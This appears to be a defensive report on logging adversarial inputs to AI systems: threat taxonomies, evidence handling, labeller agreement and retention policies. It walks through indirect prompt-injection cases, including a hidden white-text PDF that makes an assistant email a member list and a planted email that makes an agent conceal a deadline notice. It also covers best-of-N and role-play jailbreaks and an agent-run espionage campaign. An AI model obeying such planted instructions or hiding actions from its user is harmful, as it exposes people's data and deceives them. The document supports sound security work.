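# Logging adversarial inputs to generative AI: threat categories, evidence and safe description

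## Adversarial inputs and the logs that record them

An adversarial input is any content that someone has made to get a generative AI model to behave in ways the system's operator forbids. It may reach the model because a user typed it or because the system retrieved it. The operator is whoever runs the system, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a public library. Operators log these inputs to notice attacks, work out afterwards what happened, and warn others. Much of the practice comes from ordinary computer security, where administrators have logged failed sign-ins and odd network traffic for decades, but the hostile material is now mostly plain language. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising a malicious input to recognising a lie, often without the context needed to be sure.

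### What reaches the model

A prompt is everything a model receives in one request. The text the user typed is often the smallest part. It usually follows the system instructions, in which the operator's developers describe the assistant's job and its limits. The prompt may also include retrieved documents, which are files, web pages or database entries that the software fetches and adds. All of this has to fit in the context window, the fixed amount of material a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

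Many systems also act through tool calls, in which the model produces a structured request, such as a recipient and a message for an email, and ordinary software carries it out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, describes a loop in which the tool's result joins the conversation as a new message and the model runs again, until the model ends its turn. An agent is a system that uses such a loop to pursue a goal someone has set, choosing its own steps.

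Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the weaknesses of generative AI systems to this. A database can keep a query strictly apart from the data it searches, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV, and the model may follow it as though the recruiter had written it.

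OpenAI's rules give system messages more authority than developer messages, and developer messages more than user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. But these rules describe how the models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow them.

### Jailbreaks, injections, attempts and successes

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its own safety rules. A prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the operator's or the user's. People often confuse the two, but either can occur alone. Someone who persuades a model with no system instructions to explain something its maker trained it to refuse has used a jailbreak without a prompt injection. A job candidate who adds an instruction to their CV telling a model to recommend them has used a prompt injection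 but not a jailbreak, because recommending a candidate breaks no safety rule.

Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people confuse it with jailbreaking. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces a passage in which he says an attack is prompt injection only if it depends on joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Willison also faulted an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for filing jailbreaks under prompt injection. The 2025 edition mostly meets this objection by putting jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", though it still describes an attacker who "injects" a jailbreak. Anyone comparing counts of injections from two organisations should first check what each counted.

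An injection is direct if the attacker typed it and indirect if the attacker placed it in content that the system reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains the term only as text that third parties plant for the model to find, which mostly excludes the direct kind. NIST uses both categories and notes that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the system's own user.

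These attacks can look like ordinary messages. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as a friendly follow-up about restructuring materials. One of its action items was to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

An input is adversarial whether or not it works, so a log has to record the attempt separately from what the system did in response. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that shows why this matters. The competition offered prizes for hijacking AI agents, and 464 people attacked 13 models from 2025 across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program confirmed that the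 agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge scored the agent's final reply on criteria that included whether it concealed the attack.

Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is about 3% of attempts or 13% of submissions, and either rate is a fair description of the results. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so most of the unjudged attempts were presumably failures, but nobody checked. The figures do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues present the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

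### Three hard cases

A novelist asks a chat assistant for a scene in which a pharmacist plans to poison a rival. The request is adversarial only if the operator forbids all dark fiction, as a children's homework service might. But role-play is also a standard jailbreak technique, which NIST lists among the manual methods. The attacker has the model adopt a persona at odds with its safety rules. A novelist and an attacker can send identical opening messages.

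Whether an input is adversarial depends on the behaviour it seeks. If the novelist goes on to ask for the real compound, the dose and a way past the toxicology screen, the input counts as adversarial, even if the novel is real. The label applies to the text and doesn't judge the person, though some writers will still find it unfair. The alternative is to guess whether someone is sincere from a few lines of chat. The definition works only if the operator's rules are clear enough to apply, and many operators will find that theirs don't cover a request made four messages into a conversation about a murder scene.

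When an operator hires a security tester to make the assistant leak its instructions, the tester's inputs are still adversarial and belong in the log. The operator wants the attempts but forbids the behaviour they aim at. In *Logging and monitoring*, a set of security notes, 0xn3va advises never excluding known testers or auditors from the log, and marking their events so that readers can filter them later. Uninvited researchers are harder to classify, because their inputs could be identical to those of a thief rehearsing an attack. OpenAI reports that its monitors can catch injection research and testing on its platform as well as attacks on users, and it also pays outsiders who demonstrate a realistic route to exposing user data.

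The last case is a user who uploads a report without knowing that somebody has planted instructions in it. The request then contains both an adversarial file and a benign question about it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for an AI agent, warns users that the content itself is a threat, as well as the sender. An operator that treats only accounts as suspect would suspend this user for an attack somebody else wrote.

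### What a log is, and who reads it

A log is a series of entries that software stores as it runs. *Logging issues*, from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, summarizes the content of a log as who did what, and when. A record is one log entry about one request, including the request's context, the safety decisions taken and the outcome.

A chat transcript, by contrast, shows the conversation as the user sees it. According to OpenAI's rules, users typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and sometimes the exchanges with tools, and may not know that system or developer messages exist. A transcript can also contain more than the model received for a given answer. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. Someone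 reading the transcript later could find a clear warning near the top and wrongly assume that the model had it when it answered.

The more serious gap is in agents. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and an instruction planted in a marketing message gets the agent to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal to the user, and only a record of the tool calls would show what happened to the notice.

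Performance monitoring tracks response times, error rates and cost. A successful injection can leave all of these looking normal, because an email tool that sends an attacker's message still works promptly and without error. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes a practitioner who says that all the actions taken "appear normal and correct" and that attackers can easily get around monitoring of query speed. This is one person's judgement, and the warning applies to security logs as much as to dashboards. David C offers a partial solution. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal their earlier attempts. Still, OWASP's *Input threats* concludes that monitoring an AI system has to cover the meaning of inputs and outputs as well as system events, which conventional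 monitoring does not attempt.

The engineer on call reads the log to find out whether something harmful is still happening and what to switch off. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling the agent's tools or limiting it to read-only ones. To do this, the engineer needs to know which tool the agent used and under whose account, but can examine the exact wording of the attack later.

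An investigator comes later and has more questions, many of which the same guidance lists: which users and sessions were involved, what prompts or retrieved content played a part, which documents the system opened, and whether data left the organisation. The wording of the prompts and content matters a great deal to the investigator. The outside auditor has to decide whether to believe the operator. OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* cites the payment-card industry's standard, which requires that an audit log let an independent person reconstruct the original sequence of events. It also says that audit trails and security logs serve different purposes and often belong in separate places, so the auditor and the investigator may be reading different files.

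### The library's PDF

Researchers at the security firm CodeIntegrity staged an attack on Notion, a workspace product with built-in AI agents. They disguised a PDF as a customer feedback report and hid in it what looked like an internal work instruction, with steps for sending client data to a server they controlled (The Decoder, *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak*). *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (Schneier, 2025) adds that the hidden text was white on a white background.

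A town library's website has a help assistant that can read uploaded files, open library documents, including the member list, and send email. A member uploads a PDF of a local history festival programme and asks for a summary. The software extracts the PDF's text and places it in the context window, after the library's system instructions and alongside the member's question. The third page contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to email the member list to an address outside the library. The assistant opens the list and calls the email tool to send it to that address as an attachment. The mail software returns a success message. The assistant then writes a four-paragraph summary of the programme, and the member closes the window.

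### Evidence that can do harm

The payload is the exact text, image or file that carries an adversarial input, in this case the PDF with the white line. It is the best evidence because the original words let an investigator search other uploads for the same line, rerun the request on an isolated copy of the assistant, and show an auditor that the instruction was in the file and not in the member's question. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. The Isle of Man centre warns that without prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove how someone manipulated the system.

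But a payload that worked once may work again, either for a person who copies it out of the log or on a model later asked to summarise the log. Prompts also often contain private information. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* notes that staff may paste confidential material into them. The library's case is worse because the assistant opened the member list and brought it into the context window, so a log of the full context would hold a second copy of the data the attacker wanted. Some material is also a crime to possess, most clearly sexual images of children, and an operator that automatically copies every upload into its log risks copying that material too.

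Ordinary security practice is to log an event without the sensitive data involved. For example, MITRE's *MID-084*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for devices, recommends recording that a user tried to sign in from a given address, but not the password. This works because a reader can fully understand the attempt without the password. It is harder to do with adversarial inputs, because the same sentence is often both sensitive and informative.

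OWASP advises logging identifiers and hashes of retrieved documents instead of their text, because data can leak from a log of the model's final input. (A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it.) This is sensible when the operator can still look up the documents, but an upload may no longer be available. The library could use a hash of its PDF to confirm that a second upload was identical, but not to recover the instruction in the white line. If the library has since deleted the PDF, nobody there can check what the instruction was.

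## How threat categories are defined

Suppose the library did keep the PDF and someone has to file it under a heading. Most security staff would write "prompt injection", which is correct but leaves out what the hidden line was meant to make the assistant do and whether it worked. The library's annual count of prompt injections would then include both this attack, which sent the member list to a stranger, and a teenager's failed attempt to make the assistant swear.

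### Five separate questions

The library needs to identify at least five things about the PDF. The channel is the route by which the input arrived, such as the chat box, an upload or a web page. The technique is the observable way somebody built the input, and the objective is what the attacker appears to want. The kind of harm is the damage that would follow if the attack worked. The outcome is how the system responded.

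Small changes to the example show that the answers vary independently. If the attacker had put the same white text on a web page that the assistant later fetched, only the channel would differ. If the text had asked for the assistant's system instructions, the objective and the harm would change, but the technique would stay the same. If the library had never given the assistant an email tool, the attack would have failed even with an identical PDF.

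Lu (2026) complains in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* that people use "prompt injection" to mean delivery, behaviour, intent, impact and technique all at once, which is convenient as shorthand but a poor basis for analysis. Older lists also mix different kinds of category. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), written for the financial industry, lists prompt injection alongside toxicity, which is a kind of output, and insecure design, which is a developer's mistake. If a bank's insecurely designed chatbot followed a planted instruction and insulted a customer, the bank could file the incident under any of the three.

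### HiddenLayer's revision

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, released its Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. APE has always separated techniques from objectives, because an analyst can see a technique in the text but has to infer what the attacker wanted. For example, an analyst can recognize role-play in a prompt, but the attacker might be using it to get customer records or a phishing email.

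The first version had a flat list of nine objectives:

- jailbreak
- task hijacking
- context leakage
- tool or agent exploitation
- data leakage
- toxic output
- hallucination
- denial of service
- filter evasion

Lu now says that the entries were different kinds of thing. Some described an intent, some an impact, some a type of failure and some a method. An attacker usually evades a filter to reach another goal, and a jailbreak may also be a step towards stealing data or triggering a tool. If an attack evades a filter, jailbreaks the model and extracts customer records, an analyst who has to choose one entry for it has three correct options. Two analysts could therefore produce different statistics from the same log without either making a mistake.

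The impact categories at the top of the new version are confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally tries to protect. Confidentiality means that private information stays private. Integrity means that the system and its data behave as the owner intended, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

Each category contains more specific objectives. Confidentiality includes exposing the system prompt, leaking another customer's data and copying the model itself. Integrity covers steering a recommendation, using a tool without authority and breaking the content policy. Availability covers slowing the service down and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the operator's bill. Only content policy violations are divided further, into subtypes such as phishing and self-harm. Lu calls this a practical choice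 and says HiddenLayer may divide other objectives if they become too broad.

One event can still fall into several categories. The library's attacker wanted private data, which is a confidentiality objective, and got it through unauthorised tool use, which HiddenLayer lists under integrity. Using the tool was only a step towards getting the data, much as evading a filter was only a step in the old list.

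Content violations also fit awkwardly under integrity. If a model explains how to poison someone, the main victim is the person poisoned, and the operator's system may be working normally in every other respect. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has a fourth class, misuse enablement, for attackers who get around a model's restrictions to misuse it. These cases seem to fit better there.

Lu gives reasons for the new layers but doesn't report testing whether analysts apply them more consistently, and HiddenLayer would benefit if customers adopted its vocabulary. However, anyone can see that the nine entries in the old list overlap, so readers don't have to trust a vendor to accept the case against it.

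### One event in several catalogues

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Much of its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. In both, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In HiddenLayer's scheme, a tactic is a family of similar techniques, so an analyst who copies a "tactic" field between the two schemes will mix up goals and methods.

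Three ATLAS techniques fit the library's PDF: indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation and LLM data leakage. Several apply because ATLAS describes the steps of an attack, and most attacks have more than one. NIST's label would be indirect prompt injection. OWASP divides input threats into evasion, prompt injection, forged agent messages, sensitive data extraction, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion, and the PDF belongs under both prompt injection and sensitive data extraction. Someone who carelessly merged three reports of the incident, one per scheme, could count one email as six events.

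The schemes differ more over jailbreaks. If a user gets past a model's safety rules by typing a role-play request, MITRE can class this as both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, because its definition of direct injection includes misusing a model to generate harmful content. NIST would class it as a direct prompting attack. FS-ISAC treats jailbreaking as a use of prompt injection and reserves the word for cases where the model stays "jailbroken" without further tricks. Willison's narrower definition of prompt injection may not cover the role-play request.

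ATLAS also counts altering a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as a jailbreak. An attacker who has downloaded a model can do this without sending a prompt, so it would not appear in any prompt log. An operator that uses MITRE's definition but reports jailbreaks only from its prompt log will therefore miss these cases.

None of these technique labels shows whether a particular attack worked. ATLAS has a maturity field, but it grades the evidence for a technique in general. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: "feasible" for techniques shown in research, "demonstrated" for those that worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" for those an attacker has used in a real incident. In the 2026 data, MITRE grades direct injection as realized and indirect injection as demonstrated.

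### Categories that depend on the operator's rules

Labels such as "phishing" or "extremist content" describe what someone is trying to get the model to produce. Whether that output is forbidden depends on the operator's rules. A company that teaches bank staff to spot fraud may want an assistant that writes fake phishing emails, but a town library presumably doesn't. Lu therefore uses the taxonomy to name the behaviour and the operator's policy to determine whether it is a violation.

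A log should record the type of content and, separately, whether the policy in force at the time forbade it. If a library bans phishing examples in March, its February records should still have the label "phishing" but should not count as violations.

Content categories can't replace techniques, either. A person who openly asks for a phishing email has used no trick, so the record has a content category but no technique. The library's PDF, by contrast, contained hidden text meant to make the assistant send an email with an attachment. The assistant's tools exist to send such emails, so no category of prohibited writing applies.

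### What 832 banned accounts showed

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic tested an established framework, ATT&CK, on real misuse. They analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the methods described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the framework's tactics.

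Most of these people were using Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack somebody else. The ATT&CK labels therefore describe what they wanted to do to a victim's network, not how they worded their prompts. Someone who asked for malware directly and someone who used an elaborate role-play to get it would receive the same label.

Malware development was the most common specific activity, with 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others). They averaged 56.4 on the researchers' risk scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

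The framework did worst on the most dangerous case, an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Its operators built software around Claude Code, a coding agent, so that the agent could carry out many stages of an attack and choose its own next steps. The operation compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100, but its ATT&CK profile contained 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had. Version 18 had labels for the individual steps but none for the way an AI agent had chained them together. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

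All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the researchers had selected accounts they could map and then looked in the summaries for the kinds of activity ATT&CK lists. The result therefore can't show how much activity falls outside the framework. They noticed the gap because they knew the GTG-1002 case well from an earlier investigation. A smaller operator could give its reviewers an "other" label and a box for notes, and have somebody read the notes.

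### The library's PDF, classified

The following table gives the library's answers to the five questions, along with the basis for each.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Indirect, through an uploaded file | The upload entry and the file |
| Technique | Instruction hidden in white text on a white background | Visible in the file |
| Objective | To obtain the member list | Inferred from the instruction |
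| Kind of harm | Confidentiality, through exposure of personal data | The contents of the list |
| Outcome | Complied: opened the list and called the email tool | Tool calls and the mail software's success message |

The attacker's objective is the least certain answer. The attacker may have wanted the list for fraud or to embarrass the library, or may have been testing whether the trick worked. The label should therefore describe only what the instruction asked for. For investigations, OWASP similarly advises separating established facts from inference and noting gaps in the evidence.

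The answers also lead to different repairs. The library could address this technique by having its software extract only text visible to a human reader. Removing the assistant's access to the member list would address the harm, whatever technique the next attacker uses. If the record contained only "prompt injection", the library would have no reason to prefer either repair.

### Inputs that resist a single label

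Many real attacks combine techniques. Lu describes prompts that mix disguised text, a faked context, emotional pressure and demands about the format of the answer. Reviewers need to record all of these, so the technique field has to accept a list. Percentages will then add up to more than 100. In Anthropic's study, the four most common technique families appeared in 69%, 65%, 56% and 55% of accounts, so a pie chart of them would be meaningless.

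In other cases the log doesn't show the user's objective. For example, a user tells the assistant to disregard its rules, receives a refusal and leaves. The reviewer can see the technique but not what the user would have asked for next. The objective should then be recorded as "unknown", and the form should distinguish this from a blank, which could mean that nobody looked.

Guru and colleagues add the components of their score, so a zero for one doesn't cancel the others. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The user meant no harm, so multiplication would give a score of zero, although most operators would want to know about the exploit.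 Because the components are added, the score measures how concerning a case is rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

Harmless text with a hostile purpose is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks the library's assistant which files it can read, whether it can send email, and whether it can see the member list. A curious member might ask all three questions, and so might an attacker planning the PDF. MITRE's Discovery tactic covers attackers learning about an AI system. But the library doesn't forbid the assistant to answer such questions, so none of these messages is adversarial by itself, whatever the person's intent.

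If an attack follows, the reviewer can add a Discovery label to the whole session. The same approach works for what HiddenLayer calls Crescendo, a conversation that begins innocently and moves towards a forbidden request in small steps. No single message contains that technique, so a form that only labels messages can't record it.

### A checkbox with too many meanings

A loosely defined category can make national statistics misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The form companies use to report to its CyberTipline has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the documentation, ticking it means that a file's content is believed to be AI-generated. But *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, reports that companies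 ticked it for newly generated images, known images in training data, text prompts that asked for such material, and attempts to upload known images to a model.

In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports. According to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material*, an Amazon spokesperson said six months later that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been checking data collected for training its models against a database of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports in that half-year therefore involved no AI-generated abuse material.

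Most of them turned out not to involve abuse material either. Amazon had set its scanner to accept loose matches so that it wouldn't miss anything. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had reported 1,098,047 items over the full year. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them and found that the other 99.60% were false positives, which Amazon retracted. A clearer checkbox would have shown that these items came from training data. To expose the false matches, the form would also have to separate what a scanner flagged from what a person had confirmed.

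NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), a statement from March, put the year's AI-related total at 1.5 million. It set aside 1.1 million reports from Amazon as containing no actionable information and divided up most of the others:

- more than 145,000 about users who altered or manipulated abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts
- more than 30,000 about attempts to generate material from an uploaded image and a text prompt
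- more than 12,000 about material found in training data
- more than 7,000 about users generating or possessing AI-generated material
- about 3,000 about other uses, such as chat-based grooming
- more than 133,000 with too little information to show how AI was involved

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives another figure, more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. This matches the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000.

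An earlier version of NCMEC's statistics page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, gave the same total of 1.5 million. NCMEC now gives "more than 400,000" there and doesn't explain the difference. Amazon's retraction is about the right size to account for it. The group of reports with too little information has also grown, from 133,000 to more than 200,000. The March categories added up to roughly 70,000 less than the total, so NCMEC may have moved the leftover reports into that group.

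A journalist looking for the number of reports about AI-generated abuse material in 2025 can find four figures from NCMEC, each measuring something different: 7,000, 182,000, 400,000 and 1.5 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes how the research institute Childlight used the 400,000 figure to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023. But Childlight warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. It wants separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and mixtures of the two.

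Even so, the Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. NCMEC has told Pfefferkorn that it is early in a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system, which should allow more detailed reports. It added that the usefulness of any form depends on what companies enter. Amazon's reports, for example, had included neither the file nor its hash.

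### How often labellers agree

Companies also missed much of the AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that reported them had marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, although the form had allowed them to do so since October 2023. Even if NCMEC staff agreed with every mark, the companies had identified only about 7% of what the staff found.

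This gap is large, but it doesn't measure how often two labellers agree, because an unmarked file may mean that the company judged it to be a real photograph or that nobody there considered the question. To measure agreement, two people have to label the same items independently and explicitly answer "no" when the label doesn't apply.

A high agreement rate can also be misleading when the category is rare. Suppose two reviewers at the library each check the same 1,000 records and each flag 50 as adversarial. They flag 20 of the same records, and each flags 30 that the other does not. They agree on 940 records, or 94%, but two people who each flagged 5% of the records at random would agree on about 90.5%, because both would leave most records unflagged.

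Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.37 is mediocre. The reviewers agreed on only 20 of the 80 records that at least one of them flagged.

An operator can test agreement between two reviewers in an afternoon, and should measure it separately for each question because a single figure for the whole form would hide differences between questions. The reviewers will probably agree more often about the channel, which the software records, than about the objective, which they have to infer.

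### Why labels need version numbers

Threat categories change even when attackers' methods stay the same. In the June revision, Lu renamed "Templating" as "Response Priming", made "Language Blindspotting" a subtype of "Translated Language" and dropped "ASCII-Art" as a separate technique. Lu also added "Pretexting", for prompts that use an invented scenario or justification to make a forbidden request look legitimate. An operator that switched to the new list that month would see recorded pretexting rise from zero, even though people have used such prompts for years.

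MITRE's catalogues change too. In November 2025, MITRE added a third kind of prompt injection, "triggered", which a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off. Before then, analysts could only classify such an attack as direct or indirect. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion had been the most common tactic in Anthropic's study, appearing in 84.4% of accounts. Guru and colleagues published that figure in June, five weeks after the split, but they had used version 18, so it is not directly comparable with counts made under version 19.

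When a category is split, the work of reclassifying old records depends on how much detail the analyst kept. Anthropic's researchers recorded techniques as well as tactics, so they could reclassify most of their observations using MITRE's published list of changes. An operator that stored only "Defense Evasion" would have to reread every record. When categories are merged, old records are easy to convert but hard to separate later. "Language Blindspotting" records can simply be relabelled "Translated Language", but nobody can then pick them out unless the original label is kept.

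Each label should include the name and version of its scheme, the most specific identifier available and the date it was assigned. When the scheme changes, the operator can add a new label and keep the old one. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces version 20 of ATT&CK, with new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. If a log omitted version numbers, AI-enabled attacks would seem to have begun that month.

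## Which inputs to log and how long to keep them

Most requests to the library's assistant are about opening hours and overdue books. Nobody can label or investigate an attack that the software didn't keep, so the staff have to decide what to keep before they know which requests will matter. Any request they keep may also contain something a member told the library in private.

Suppose the library shares its assistant with other libraries across the country, and together they handle 1,000,000 requests a year, of which 1,000 are adversarial. A classifier scores each request and flags those whose score passes a threshold. If it catches 95% of the adversarial requests and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones, it flags 950 adversarial requests, misses 50, and also flags 9,990 ordinary requests.

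### Four selection policies

Logging everything would keep the content of all million requests, including every attack. On its cloud platform, Google does this for models from other companies that it designates "Advanced AI", such as Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, storing every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Even this policy can miss attacks. A 30-day log never holds the whole of an attack that unfolds over three months, and a log of only what users typed omits the wording of an attack that arrives in a web page.

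Logging only flagged inputs is cheaper and more private. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may store a customer's prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity. If the libraries logged only flagged requests, they would keep 10,940 and lose the 50 attacks that the classifier missed. Those 50 would probably include the newest techniques, because developers train classifiers on attacks they already know about. The staff couldn't use the log to find out what the classifier had missed, because the software wouldn't have kept those requests.

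A random 1% sample would contain 10,000 requests and about 10 attacks, so any particular attack has a 99% chance of being absent. The sample is good for estimating how common attacks are, because the selection doesn't depend on the classifier, but it is poor for finding attacks the classifier missed. The 989,060 unflagged requests include 50 attacks, or about 1 in 20,000. A 1% sample of the unflagged requests would contain half an attack on average, so staff who read it all and found none would learn very little.

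Sampling single requests also breaks up sequences. If an attacker sends ten messages, a 1% sample of requests will include two or more of them less than one time in 200. Sampling whole conversations keeps the messages together.

Microsoft uses a different kind of sample for the models it sells through its Foundry platform. When its algorithms find signs of recurring abuse by a customer, it may select some of that customer's prompts and answers for review. This is a reasonable way to investigate suspected abuse, but not to estimate how common abuse is among all customers.

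The fourth policy is to log facts about every request, such as its time, account, classifier score and tool calls, and to keep the content only when a request is flagged. The log would then hold these facts about the 50 missed attacks but not their text. If the classifier had missed the white text in the library's PDF, the log would show an upload, then the opening of the member list, then an email to an outside address. An engineer could act on that record, and an investigator would have good reason to suspect the PDF but could not read the instruction in it.

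| Policy | Content kept, out of 1,000,000 requests | Attacks it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | Those slower than the deletion schedule, or outside what the software captures |
| Flagged only | 10,940 | The 50 that the classifier missed, and the harmless-looking steps before a flagged one |
| Random sample of 1% | 10,000 | About 990 of the 1,000 |
| Facts about all, content if flagged | 10,940 | None entirely, but the wording of 50 |

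An operator can also combine the first and last policies by keeping all content for a few weeks and then deleting whatever nobody has flagged. The operator can then reassess an earlier request if later evidence changes how it looks. Several large providers do roughly this, though not all of their customers have welcomed it.

### Refused, failed and borderline attempts

Refused requests are worth logging, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a good reason. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance and the chances are independent, 300 variations give the attacker about a 78% chance of at least one success. A log that includes refusals would show the whole campaign instead of a single odd request, probably in time to stop it, provided the software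 writes each record before a safety check can reject the request.

Failed attacks are worth logging for a similar reason. An injection may get the assistant to try to send an email that the mail software rejects because of a mistyped address. The attacker can correct the address and try again, and the model has already followed the instruction once. About 97% of the attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' hijacking competition did not count as successes, so an operator who kept only successes from similar traffic would discard nearly all the evidence about how attackers work.

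Borderline inputs score just below the threshold for a flag. One is usually insignificant, but twenty from one account in an hour should be reviewed. An operator can set a lower threshold for keeping content than for blocking a request, because storing a message by mistake harms the user less than refusing to answer by mistake. Storage still reduces the user's privacy, so the lower threshold should be paired with a short retention period.

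Refusals also include the operator's mistakes. The novelist writing about a poisoned rival may be refused help with an ordinary scene, and unless that refusal is logged, the library's staff won't learn that the assistant refuses legitimate requests from writers.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic disagree about retention, but they agree that some attacks are visible only across several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an explanation of the disguised threats: each request looks like ordinary research on its own, but together the requests may reveal an attempted cyberattack.

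In the library's case, the harmless questions about files, email and the member list might come from three different accounts. A classifier that checks each message separately should pass them all. A program that compares accounts might detect that the questions came from one network address within ten minutes and that a PDF followed.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen credentials. A thief who uses a company's account may send requests that would be unremarkable from somebody else but differ from the account's usual behaviour. The provider can detect the thief from that difference only if it has kept records of the account's earlier use.

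The same difficulty arises within a single agent's task. OpenAI mentions a system that continues to act after someone has told it to stop. The action may be wrong only because of that earlier instruction.

If the software keeps only flagged messages, the early messages of an attack spread over several messages are gone by the time the last one is flagged. If it holds all content for 30 days, it can save the earlier messages along with the flagged one, although an attacker who knows the period can wait until the earlier messages are deleted before continuing. Records of account, time and tool calls contain less private material than the conversations, so the operator can more easily justify keeping them long enough to connect a probe in January with a theft in March.

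### What the assistant reads

All of this assumes that the hostile text is in a user's message, but it may be on a web page that the assistant reads. In April 2026, Google published a study of how often people already plant such text. Its researchers looked for text aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages.

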